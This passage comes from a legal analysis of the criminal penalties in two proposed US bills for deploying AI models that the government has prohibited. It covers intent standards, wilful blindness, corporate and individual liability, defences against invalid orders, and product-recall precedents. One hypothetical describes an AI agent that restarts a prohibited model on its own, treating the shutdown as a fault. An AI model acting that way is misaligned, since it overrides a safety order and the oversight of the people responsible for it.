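The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty applies only to "a person bound by" the order, but the criminal clause omits those words. An investor who persuaded the chief executive to ignore the order could therefore be guilty of inducing a violation, even if the investor had no part in running the model.

Proving that a prohibition was in force could be hard. Under the Senate bill, the Under Secretary may prohibit a model only if notice goes out within five days of the end of the review. If an official sent it on the sixth day, the defence could argue that no prohibition existed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the prosecutor would need to prove when the order was served, when the developer had to comply, and that the order hadn't lapsed by the day of the alleged crime.

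### Whether "knowingly" covers the prohibition

Suppose Google resells access to a competitor's model without knowing that the Under Secretary prohibited its deployment yesterday. On a literal reading of the Senate bill, Google has deployed a prohibited model, and it knew that it was selling access. Whether it committed a crime depends on whether "knowingly" applies only to "deployed" or also to "in violation of subsection (a)".

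The best precedent for applying "knowingly" only to the deployment, and not to the prohibition, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971). The company had shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a regulation required. The law punished anyone who "knowingly violates" such a regulation. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the company had to know what it was shipping but didn't have to know about the regulation. Someone who honestly thought the containers held distilled water would be innocent. The Court reasoned that anyone who handles dangerous products should expect regulation, so the law can presume that they know the rules.

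In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), a federal appeals court took the same approach to a permit issued to a single sewage plant in Hawaii. The plant's managers had discharged sludge into the ocean in breach of the permit. The court held that prosecutors had to prove the managers knew they were discharging the sludge, but not that they knew the discharge broke the permit. A prohibition order is similar to a permit in that it also sets rules for one company.

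A prosecutor could add that frontier developers are hardly casual shippers, since they know that the government reviews their models.

However, the law whose grammar most resembles the Senate bill's has been read in favour of the accused. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the co-owner of a sandwich shop had bought food stamps from an undercover agent at a discount. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" acquired food stamps "in any manner not authorized" by the rules. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this wording left unclear whether the buyer had to know the purchase was unauthorised. It held that the government had to prove he did know, partly because the other reading would make criminals of people who had done nothing apparently wrong. It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about the scope of a criminal law in favour of the accused.

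Justice Byron White dissented in *Liparota*, but part of his dissent would also help Google. He considered a law against knowingly selling a security without a permit. In his view, a seller who knew they had no permit would be guilty even if they didn't know the law required one. Under the Senate bill, that seller is like a developer who knows about the prohibition but not that breaking it is a crime. Google is more like a seller who wrongly believed they had a permit. White doubted, though, that "knowingly" in the food stamp law applied to anything beyond the verbs, and a prosecutor could likewise argue that in the bill it applies only to "deployed".

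Later cases have mostly followed *Liparota*. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that someone had altered so it could fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. The owner said it had never fired that way for him. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the feature that made the gun illegal. The Court noted that many Americans lawfully own guns and that the offence carried up to ten years in prison.

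In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a foreign student lost his immigration status after his university dismissed him for poor grades. He then fired two guns at a shooting range, and a jury convicted him of having a gun while unlawfully in the country. The judge had told the jury that prosecutors didn't need to prove he knew his presence was unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by seven votes to two. It presumes that Congress wants prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind for each element that turns innocent conduct into a crime. It makes an exception for some regulatory offences, but typically only when the penalties are minor, and it described Rehaif's ten-year maximum sentence as harsh.

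*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing opioids. In the drug law, the phrase "Except as authorized" comes before the word "knowingly". The Supreme Court still held that, once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation to prescribe, the government must prove that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unauthorised. According to the National Law Review, the decision narrowed the definition of a knowing violation.

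These cases make it likely that a court would require proof that the defendant knew of the prohibition. Releasing a frontier model is ordinary business, and only the prohibition makes it a crime. The maximum sentence is ten years, as it was in *Staples* and *Rehaif*, whereas the acid shipper's offence carried at most one year. The acid regulation was also public, but the Senate bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish a prohibition, so another company might have no way to look it up.

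The government's best reply is that a model that has failed an official safety review is more like a hand grenade than a food stamp. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Freed* (1971) that a person with unregistered grenades can be guilty without knowing they are unregistered, because nobody thinks having grenades is innocent. But a grenade is obviously dangerous, while a company that resells models may be unable to tell a prohibited one from a permitted one. The comparison therefore works only for a defendant who knows about the failed review, and that defendant probably knows about the prohibition too.

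The choice of reading matters mainly for resellers, companies that fine-tune someone else's model, and employees outside the small group that deals with the government. Prosecutors could easily prove that the developer that received the notice knew of the prohibition, so either reading would lead to much the same result for it. Congress could settle the question by adding "knowing that the Under Secretary had prohibited it" to the offence. The food stamp law used similar wording for shops, which had to know that someone had misused the stamps they cashed in to be guilty.

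The accused must also know which model they are deploying. An engineer who releases a prohibited model because they loaded the wrong file by mistake hasn't knowingly deployed it. It's less clear whether the accused must know how much computation went into training the model. *Staples* suggests that people must know the features that make a thing illegal, but if somebody already knows that the Under Secretary has prohibited the model, also knowing the amount of computation adds little to their guilt.

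### What "willfully" adds

The standard case on wilfulness is *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan had other people buy pistols for him, filed off the serial numbers and resold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn without a federal dealer's licence. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew about the licensing rule.

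The Court had required more in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He learned that cash payments above $10,000 had to be reported to the government, so he bought cashier's cheques at several banks, each for less than that amount. The Court held that he was guilty only if he knew that splitting up the payments was itself illegal. Congress removed that requirement from the offence later the same year. In *Bryan*, the Court explained that it keeps the stricter rule for highly technical laws, such as tax laws, under which people could be convicted for conduct that seems innocent.

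Most prosecutions under the FRONTIER Act would probably follow *Bryan*, so the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the accused had read section 8 or knew about the prison term. But the offence is wilfully violating an order, and it's hard to see how someone who has never heard of the order could do that, even if they suspected that the release broke some other law.

An honest mistake about the order could also defeat the charge. Suppose a developer's staff put the model back online on day 46 because they believe a provisional order lapsed after 45 days. The Secretary had issued a final order on day 44, but the email giving notice of it went to an executive who was on holiday. The staff have violated the final order, but not wilfully.

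The stricter rule in *Ratzlaf* might apply to the FRONTIER Act's provision on new models trained "in substantial part" on a prohibited model's answers. The bill does not define "in substantial part". A defence lawyer could fairly argue that the provision is a technical rule covering conduct that seems innocent, so the government should have to prove that the accused knew the new model was illegal. That argument would fail on the facts if the developer's own staff had written that the new model was "basically the banned one".

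If courts read the Senate bill to require knowledge of the prohibition, the two bills' standards are much closer than they look. A person who knows that a federal official has forbidden a release will almost always know that the release is unlawful. The standards would differ mainly when someone knows about the order but honestly misunderstands what it forbids.

### Deliberate ignorance

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny knowing it. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which it applied a rule from criminal law. A Hong Kong company copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not mention the copying. The Court treated the company as knowing about the patent.

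Wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness, such as falling behind on email, isn't enough, and neither is recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An executive who tells staff "don't forward me anything from Commerce this week" because they expect an order probably meets both requirements.

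Prosecutors can readily use wilful blindness to prove that someone acted "knowingly". It can also help to prove that someone acted wilfully, although courts are more cautious about this use. In *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), a tax case, a federal appeals court held that a jury could consider whether the accused had deliberately avoided learning what the law required.

The FRONTIER Act adds a difficulty for prosecutors because an order binds people outside the developer and its affiliates only if they have "actual notice" of it. A manager at a cloud company who deliberately stayed ignorant could argue that they never had actual notice, so the order did not bind them. That argument would be weak if the manager knew that an order existed and avoided only its details, but stronger if they had heard only a rumour.

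### Two existing laws on defying government orders

Congress can define "knowingly" to cover people who should have known but didn't. The enforcement section of the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978, *15 USC 3414*, defines acting knowingly as having either actual knowledge or the "constructive knowledge" that a reasonable person would have in similar circumstances.

If the Senate bill used that definition, the executive who was behind on their email might well be guilty, because a reasonable executive who expected a government decision would have checked. That would be very harsh for an offence with a ten-year maximum. The gas law is milder than it first appears, because its criminal penalties apply only to people who act "knowingly and willfully". The penalty for defying one of the President's emergency orders on gas supplies is also only a fine of up to $50,000 per violation, with no prison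 term. The Senate bill doesn't define "knowingly", so a court would almost certainly require actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which gave the government power to direct private production for national defence, is closer to the FRONTIER Act. Under *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, a Federal Emergency Management Agency rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, wilfully violating an "official action" under the 1950 Act is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The FRONTIER Act would allow ten times the prison term and a hundred times the fine for the same basic conduct, defying an official's instruction to a company.

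The emergency agency's rule also covers more kinds of involvement than the FRONTIER Act. It forbids people to "solicit, influence, or permit" someone else's violation, and to deliver goods if they have "reason to believe" that the recipient will use them in a violation. The FRONTIER Act covers directing, inducing and procuring, but not permitting. A manager who sees a colleague about to release a prohibited model and says nothing would probably break a rule like the agency's but not the FRONTIER Act.

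### The 2025 executive order on regulatory crimes

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, that discourages prosecutors from charging people with breaking federal regulations. The order directs agencies to focus on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. It especially discourages prosecuting strict-liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind.

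The executive order probably wouldn't apply to either AI offence. It covers any "Federal regulation that is enforceable by a criminal penalty", but Congress itself would create these crimes, and they would punish people for defying an order to one developer rather than for breaking a regulation. In its April report under the executive order, the Department of Justice (2026) identified only 62 regulatory offences of its own, explaining that it typically enforces crimes that Congress has enacted.

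Latham & Watkins' *Key Insights on President Trump’s Executive Order Limiting Criminal Enforcement* (2025) suggests that the order would not cover a prohibition written by an official, though a defence lawyer might argue that such a prohibition is effectively a regulation. The law firm places wildlife-import rules outside the order because the statute itself contains the crime and already requires knowledge. Both AI bills also contain the crime and require knowledge.

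The order also exempts laws and regulations "related to national security or defense". This exemption plainly covers the Senate bill, since the Under Secretary may prohibit a model only because of risks to national security. Whether it covers the FRONTIER Act is less certain, because that Act's test is deaths, injuries and property damage. In any case, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a judge wouldn't dismiss a charge because a prosecutor had ignored the order.

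The policy behind the order could still influence whom prosecutors choose to charge. Under its general policy on regulatory offences, the Justice Department considers the harm or risk, the possible gain, the person's expertise and any evidence that they knew they were breaking the law. All of these factors would favour charging a developer that openly defied a prohibition. In the reseller example, Google would have a good case for a civil fine instead, even if a court held that it could be convicted without knowing about the prohibition.

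Other agencies seem able to work under the President's order. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which enforces the gas law, already refers serious cases of knowing and wilful violation of its own orders to the Justice Department. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the commission issued guidance in June 2025 on whether that policy was consistent with the President's order. A later President could also revoke the order, as President Biden did in 2021 with a similar one from Trump's first term.

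### Loose drafting in the two offences

The Senate bill punishes a person "determined to have" knowingly deployed a prohibited model, without specifying who decides this. A judge would read the phrase as meaning a conviction after an ordinary trial, because the Constitution doesn't allow the Under Secretary to decide who is guilty. But the bill also uses "determines" for the Under Secretary's decision about whether a model is too risky, so a reader could think that the same official decides guilt. The usual wording, "whoever knowingly deploys", would have avoided the problem.

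The Senate bill's criminal clause also provides for prison but not a fine, and a company can't go to prison. However, a general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, authorises fines for federal crimes. For a serious crime, the maximum is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. If a prohibited model earned $18.5 million a day for 30 days and a court counted all of that as gain, the maximum fine would be $1.11 billion. The company would argue that the court should subtract its costs first.

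The same law would apply to the FRONTIER Act, so a criminal fine could exceed $1 million per violation. This helps the government because each day counts as a separate violation only for the civil penalty. A company that kept a model online for a month might have committed only one criminal violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million before any calculation based on gain.

Neither bill mentions attempts. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so trying to commit an offence is a crime only if Congress has made it one. Suppose federal agents arrive while an employee is still uploading a prohibited model's weights to a public website. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, so the employee probably hasn't deployed it. If two people had agreed to publish the weights, prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. An employee acting alone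 might have committed no crime under either bill.

This gap matters most for open-weight models, although the FRONTIER Act would allow an injunction before the upload finished. Congress could close the gap by adding the words "or attempts to" to either offence.

### Six cases

The table is based on three assumptions: that a valid order forbids all deployment of a model, that a court applying the Senate bill would require proof that the defendant knew of the prohibition, and that both offences can apply to individual employees.

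| What happens | 2024 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive releases the model after receiving the order | Guilty | Guilty | State of mind, which is easy to prove |
| An automated rollout continues and nobody stops it | Uncertain, even if staff knew | Guilty if someone in charge knew and let it run | The act |
| The developer sells a fine-tuned version under a new name | Probably not guilty, unless the change is trivial | Guilty, if those responsible knew where it came from | The model |
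| An engineer avoids reading the order and releases the model | Guilty, if the avoidance was deliberate | Probably guilty, on the same condition | State of mind |
| A lawyer wrongly advises that a partial release is allowed | Uncertain | Probably not guilty | State of mind |
| An AI agent restores access without instruction | Not guilty until a person learns of it | Not guilty until a person learns of it | A person with the required state of mind |

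To convict an executive who released a model after an order prohibiting it was served, the prosecutor would need the record of service, the message approving the release and evidence that the model was available to the public. The executive could say they hadn't understood the order, but a jury can infer knowledge from behaviour. In *Liparota*, the Court noted that the shop owner had done part of the deal in a back room. Releasing a model at 3 am and leaving it out of the company's public list of models would be similar evidence.

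Suppose an automated rollout gives another tenth of the customers access every hour from 9 am, and the order arrives at noon. The Senate bill defines deployment as "an action taken by" a developer, and the staff acted before the prohibition existed. A prosecutor could reply that the company provides access each time its servers answer a request, but that argument, though reasonable, is not one to rely on in a criminal trial. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, because an order to suspend deployment requires the developer to stop making the model available. If the person in charge knew about both the order and the rollout and let the rollout continue past the deadline, they probably violated the order wilfully. If everyone had forgotten about the rollout, nobody committed a crime under either bill, though the company could still owe civil penalties.

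A developer might fine-tune a prohibited model and deploy it under a new name. A FRONTIER Act order normally covers modified versions automatically, and the new name would help the prosecutor, since companies rarely hide a product's origin when they think it is legal. The Senate bill has no rule covering modified versions, so a judge who wasn't sure whether the new version was the prohibited model should apply the rule of lenity and acquit. But if the developer had changed only the name or a handful of weights, a jury could easily find that it was the same model.

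An engineer receives an email with the subject line "Federal order: stop deployment today", guesses what it says, and approves the release without opening it. This is close to a textbook case of wilful blindness, and the subject line alone probably gives the engineer actual notice under the FRONTIER Act. If the subject line had been "Legal update" and the engineer had 300 unread messages, the prosecutor would have shown only carelessness.

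The developer asks its lawyer whether it may keep serving 50 hospitals, and the lawyer wrongly says yes. Under the FRONTIER Act, managers who honestly believed this advice didn't know that the release was unlawful, so they didn't act wilfully. The advice wouldn't protect them if they had hidden important facts from the lawyer, as the company in *Global-Tech* did.

The result under the Senate bill depends on what "knowingly" requires. The managers knew that the Under Secretary had prohibited the model and that they were providing access to it, and Justice White would probably have considered that enough. But the majority in *Liparota* required the shop owner to know that his purchase was unauthorised, and these managers thought their release was authorised. Later cases slightly favour the managers. This is the clearest example of the FRONTIER Act's wording making a conviction harder.

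Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its services running. The agent detects that a prohibited model is offline, treats this as a fault and restarts the model. The Senate bill defines a person as "an individual or entity", and an AI agent is neither in the ordinary legal sense, so it can't commit the offence. The staff didn't know about the restart, so they haven't committed it either.

The prosecutor would have a better case if the agent had restarted the model twice before and the staff had left its permissions unchanged. Even that looks more like recklessness than wilful blindness, because the staff knew about the risk but didn't avoid learning whether the agent had restarted the model again. Once an engineer sees that the model is back online, the case becomes much like that of the automated rollout, and the company's logs will show how long the engineer waited before switching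 the model off.

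## Who can be charged and what they can say in defence

When a developer defies a prohibition, prosecutors can charge the company, the people who took part in the release, or both. The company is usually easier to convict, because the law treats what employees do and know at work as the company's own actions and knowledge. But only individuals can go to prison. Any defendant might argue that the order was never valid, and the bills deal badly with that defence.

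### How a company commits a crime

In *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of a crime its employee commits. Federal courts generally require that the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. The employee needn't be senior. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction after a purchasing agent illegally threatened a supplier with a boycott, even though his manager had told him not to.

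If one engineer wilfully puts a prohibited model back online to keep customers happy, the developer is probably guilty too, even if the chief executive had emailed all staff to forbid it.

The case is harder when no single employee knew enough. Suppose a cloud company's lawyers know that the Commerce Department has prohibited a certain model, but don't know that their company hosts it under another name. The operations team knows which model it is hosting, but hasn't heard of the prohibition.

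The main precedent for adding together what different employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several cheques for smaller sums. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among departments and shouldn't escape liability because of it.

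Critics object that a company doesn't have a guilty mind just because three innocent people each knew part of the facts. If nobody put the facts together, the company was badly organised, which is usually negligence and not a crime. The bank made much the same argument. In a civil fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction.

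The Boston case is also weaker support for the theory than it looks, because there was evidence that one employee knew all the relevant facts. A teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't report one because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury acquitted McDonough, Murphy and another head teller, and convicted only the bank.

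Even in that case, combined knowledge wasn't enough for a conviction, because the offence required wilfulness. The jury also had to find either that an employee acted wilfully or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the cloud company would probably be innocent unless it had ignored warnings or made no effort to pass orders on to its operations team. The Senate bill requires only knowledge, so employees' combined knowledge might be enough to convict a company that the bill covers. The two standards could therefore produce different results for a large company, though they are close for an individual.

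### What a convicted company would pay

A court could fine a company convicted under the U.S. Senate bill, although the bill's criminal clause provides only for prison. Under 18 U.S.C. 3551, judges sentence an organisation to a fine or probation, and the general fines law (18 U.S.C. 3571) sets the maximum fine.

For a frontier developer, the usual limit of $500,000 is trivial, so prosecutors would want the alternative maximum of twice the gain or loss, but they may find it hard to get. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove beyond reasonable doubt how much the prohibited model earned. A judge can also refuse to apply the alternative maximum if it would make sentencing too long or complicated.

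Prosecutors sought a fine of up to $562 million against Pacific Gas and Electric after one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. They dropped that request while the jury was deliberating. The jury convicted the company on six counts, and the judge fined it $3 million.

The judge also put the company on probation for five years with an outside monitor. A frontier developer might mind that more than the fine, because a monitor with access to its servers could check whether the model was still running. Neither bill gives officials a routine power to do this.

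### The executive, the engineer, the director and the cloud partner

Since only a developer can "deploy" a model under the Senate bill, an executive could argue that the company deployed it and they did not. That argument would probably fail because of 18 U.S.C. 2, which applies to all federal crimes. It treats anyone who helps with a crime, or who wilfully causes another person to do the forbidden act, as if they had committed it themselves. But prosecutors who relied on the rule about causing an act would have to prove wilfulness, and so would lose some of the advantage of the bill's lower standard, "knowingly".

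The U.S. House of Representatives bill applies to executives more directly, because it punishes anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. An executive who told an engineer to release the model would be guilty even if the engineer had never heard of the government's order prohibiting it. The clause adds little to the general law, which already covers commanding, inducing and procuring a crime, but it gives executives a clear warning.

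An engineer who knows about the order and releases the model anyway is guilty under the FRONTIER Act, even if a manager told them to. The engineer must have known in time to refuse. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug deal in which somebody fired a gun, the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must know about the gun early enough to walk away. An engineer who hears about the order an hour after the release hasn't committed a crime by releasing the model, but might commit one by keeping it running. Prosecutors would often prefer to offer an engineer leniency in return for evidence against an executive.

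A director who votes for the release has helped to direct it. One who knows about the plan and says nothing has probably committed no crime under either bill, because failing to prevent a crime is usually an offence only if the law imposes a duty to act, as it does on food and drug executives. Shareholders could still sue a silent director. A director who also helps to hide the release may be guilty of concealing a serious crime, which carries up to three years in prison (18 U.S.C. 4).

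A cloud company that knowingly helps a developer defy a FRONTIER Act order is itself violating the order. Under the Senate bill, an ordinary hosting company could be guilty only of helping the developer commit a crime. It couldn't be convicted on that basis if the developer obeyed the order and only the hosting company kept hosting the model, because the developer would have committed no crime.

Prosecutors could also use conspiracy law to charge people with minor roles in the plan. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), each member of a conspiracy is responsible for the foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further it. Daniel Pinkerton was convicted of tax offences that his brother committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. A marketing manager who knowingly joined a plan to relaunch a prohibited model could therefore face the full ten years, even if they never worked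 on the model itself.

### The defence that the order was invalid

A developer that defies an order may argue at its trial that the government had no real evidence of danger. Whether the judge should consider this argument depends on which order the developer defied and whether a court could have reviewed that order.

| Order the defendant broke | Could a court have reviewed it? | Can the defendant challenge it at the trial? |
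|---|---|---|
| Prohibition under the 2024 Senate bill | Yes, under ordinary administrative law | Probably, unless the defendant has already sued and lost |
| FRONTIER Act final order | Yes, in Washington | Uncertain; the bill's wording is unclear |
| Provisional order followed by a final order | Only once the final order existed | Probably not, if there was time to sue before the trial |
| Provisional order that simply lapsed | No, except on constitutional grounds | Not under the bill's wording, but the Constitution probably requires it |

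The government would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944). During the Second World War, a federal official set maximum prices for beef, and Albert Yakus and other dealers charged more. They wanted to prove at their trials that the official had set the prices unlawfully. But the price-control law allowed only a special court to consider whether a price was valid. Sellers had to protest to the official within 60 days before they could go to that court, and the dealers had never protested.

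The Court upheld their convictions because they had ignored an adequate opportunity to challenge the prices. It also noted that nobody had to keep selling beef in the meantime. A developer can likewise take its model offline while it sues.

Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress can't make a judge enforce a criminal law while forbidding the judge to ask whether it is valid. Three months later, Congress amended the price-control law to let defendants ask the trial court for permission to take their objections to the special court.

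The majority in *Yakus* didn't decide what should happen when the government puts someone on trial while they are diligently challenging the rule. A developer that sued promptly over a FRONTIER Act order could easily be in that position. It would be sensible for the trial judge to wait for the court in Washington to rule.

#### Final orders

The FRONTIER Act bars courts from re-examining the validity of a final order "in an action under subsection (m)". That subsection contains both the civil penalties and the crime, but the only "action" it describes is a civil suit by the Attorney General. Another clause in section 8 refers to each "action or proceeding" under the same subsection, which suggests that the drafters knew the difference between the two terms. A defendant could therefore fairly argue that the bar doesn't apply to a criminal trial.

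The government would point to the clause's heading, "Enforcement proceedings", which sounds broad enough to cover a prosecution. It could add that only the federal district court in Washington may issue an order "affecting the effectiveness or enforcement" of an emergency order.

The wording matters because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025) that judges in enforcement cases may decide for themselves whether an agency has interpreted the law correctly, unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The Court gave the Clean Water Act as an example of a clear bar on such review, because that law mentions both civil and criminal proceedings. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could remove the doubt by using the same words. The Senate bill has no bar, so defendants could normally challenge the prohibition at trial.

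The U.S. Supreme Court also warned that barring such challenges raises serious constitutional questions, especially for people who had no good reason to sue earlier. This would help an engineer more than the developer, because under section 8 only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have the order lifted, and few engineers would sue over an order addressed to their employer.

Even if the bar applies to criminal trials, a defendant could argue that the document wasn't a final order. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978). The government had charged a demolition company with breaking an asbestos rule under the Clean Air Act, which barred courts from reviewing "emission standards" in criminal cases. The Court held that the company could argue that the rule wasn't an emission standard, and agreed that it wasn't, because it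 regulated how companies demolished buildings and set no limit on emissions.

That argument is narrow, because the judge may consider what kind of document it is but not whether the evidence supported it. It could still succeed if the Secretary was careless and, for example, left out the written finding or issued the final order after the provisional one had lapsed. The defence can show either mistake from the documents alone.

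#### Provisional orders

Provisional orders are a much bigger problem for prosecutors because section 8 limits court review. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order in March, the developer ignores it, and the order lapses in April without a final one. The case goes to trial the following year. Read literally, the bill would let a jury send an executive to prison for defying an order even though no court had been allowed to examine the evidence behind it.

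*Yakus* doesn't support that result, because the dealers could have gone to court. A closer case is *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), in which the government prosecuted two men for returning to the country after being deported. An immigration judge had ordered the deportations at a hearing so flawed that it deprived them of their right to appeal. The Supreme Court held that when prosecutors use an official decision to prove a crime, the accused can challenge that decision in the criminal case if they had no meaningful chance to have a court review it earlier.

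The developer's hearing before the Secretary wouldn't solve this problem, because the Secretary isn't a court. A judge would probably allow the defence, either by reading the ban on review as applying only to civil lawsuits or by holding the ban unconstitutional in that case. The government couldn't safely rely on a conviction under a provisional order until an appeals court had settled whether the defence is allowed.

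A safer route for the government is for the Attorney General to get an injunction enforcing the provisional order, because anyone who ignores it is then defying a judge. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders had marched in defiance of a state court's injunction. The Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional, because the marchers hadn't first asked a court to lift it. That rule is harsh but well established for court orders. A developer could try to argue that its case is different because section 8 gave the judge no choice about issuing the injunction.

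It wouldn't help an executive much to say that they honestly believed the order was invalid. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot had stopped filing tax returns. The Supreme Court held that misunderstanding what the tax law required could be a defence to a charge of wilfulness, but that believing the law was unconstitutional could not. Someone who has concluded that an order is invalid has usually understood what it requires.

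### Unclear terms, official assurances and legal advice

The Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids. The bank in Boston argued that it had no fair warning that the reporting rule covered withdrawals made with several cheques. The First Circuit disagreed, because the rule defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash, and the teller had handed over all the cash at once each time. Courts would probably treat an AI order the same way, so a developer that restored the model named in the order couldn't complain that the rule on derived models is vague. The complaint would be much stronger from a developer whose new model was trained only partly on the old one's answers.

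A defendant can also argue that an official told them the conduct was legal. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and the state then prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court overturned most of the convictions. Courts usually require that the official had authority over the matter and knew the relevant facts, and that the defendant reasonably relied on what the official said.

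Frontier developers talk to many officials, so misunderstandings are likely. If a government model tester says on the phone that a small trial is fine, the developer shouldn't rely on that, because only the Secretary can lift a FRONTIER Act order, and only in writing. The call might still help an engineer show that they didn't act wilfully.

Honest reliance on a lawyer's advice can help in the same way, but a defendant who uses this defence normally has to show prosecutors what they told the lawyer. An executive who emailed the lawyer "find me a reason to keep it on" would be better off not using it.

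### When a hospital depends on the model

Suppose a hospital uses the model to watch for signs of sepsis in intensive care, and an order requires the developer to switch it off within an hour. The developer keeps it running for that hospital overnight while nurses arrange to check patients by hand. The developer could plead necessity, arguing that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm and had no reasonable legal alternative.

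Federal courts rarely accept a necessity defence. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a medical necessity defence from a group that supplied marijuana to seriously ill patients, because Congress had decided that the drug had no accepted medical use. The Court also questioned whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that isn't in the statute.

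The developer can partly answer this, because section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to consider a model's benefits, so perhaps nobody had weighed the patients' safety against the danger. But the developer could apply for an exemption for the hospital, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The defence is therefore plausible on the first night but weak after two weeks. It would fail if the developer used one hospital's needs as a reason to keep serving all its customers.

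Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge anyone for keeping a prohibited model running for one night in an intensive care unit, but hospitals and power companies shouldn't have to depend on prosecutors' discretion. The Secretary could avoid most such cases by giving critical users a later deadline in the order, provided those users weren't the source of the danger.

### Whether defying an order should be a crime

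The main argument for a criminal penalty is that a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. The judge in Boston fined the bank $1.24 million for the 31 offences, though the maximum was $15.5 million. An executive may accept a fine of that size on the company's behalf, but would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

The length of the prison sentence probably matters less than the sponsors assume. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A ten-year maximum won't do much to deter secret internal use if nobody inspects the servers.

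One objection is that the threat of prison would frighten careful employees more than reckless ones. A prohibited model usually needs repair, and the engineers who understand it best might refuse to work on it. Others might stop putting safety concerns in writing in case a prosecutor reads them later. The FRONTIER Act punishes only wilful violations, so an honest mistake isn't a crime, but an innocent engineer could still spend a year under investigation and a lot of money on lawyers. Congress could reduce the fear by protecting anyone who follows the Commerce Department's written instructions for the repair.

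In most cases, jurors wouldn't have to settle technical arguments that divide experts, because the order names the model and the jury only has to decide whether the defendant knowingly kept it available. Such arguments are a much greater concern with new models trained on a prohibited model's answers. Congress could leave those cases to civil penalties until the Secretary has named the new model in an order.

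The most serious objection is that prosecutors, who answer to the President through the Attorney General, might choose their targets politically. A defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a politically selective prosecution. But under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), to obtain government records supporting that claim, the defendant must first produce some evidence that the government did not prosecute similar offenders. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so there may be no similar offender.

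Supporters can reply that prosecutors would need a grand jury's approval and then a unanimous verdict from twelve jurors, which are better safeguards than a company has against an export-control letter. Export law also already allows a hostile administration to threaten executives with up to 20 years in prison. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps when a President protects a favoured company, because the Attorney General can decline to prosecute it and the President can pardon its executives.

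Congress could meet part of the objection by limiting the crime to final orders that a court has had a fair chance to review. Prosecutors would then have to rely on contempt of court during the provisional stage, when the danger may be greatest. An executive who ignored the Secretary's provisional order would risk only a civil penalty until a judge issued an injunction.

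## How product recalls and grounding orders are enforced

No US court has tried anyone for defying an order against an AI model, but federal agencies have been stopping the sale or use of dangerous products for decades. Their enforcement rarely leads to prison. The best-known prosecutions have mostly been for hiding a danger from the government rather than openly defying an order.

### Consumer products

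The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. It can order a company to stop selling a product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund what it has already sold. But unless the company agrees, the CPSC must first hold a formal hearing, which can take years. In August 2012 it began a case against Zen Magnets, which sold small, powerful magnets that children could swallow, but it didn't order a recall until October 2017. If the danger is imminent, the CPSC can ask a federal judge to act sooner.

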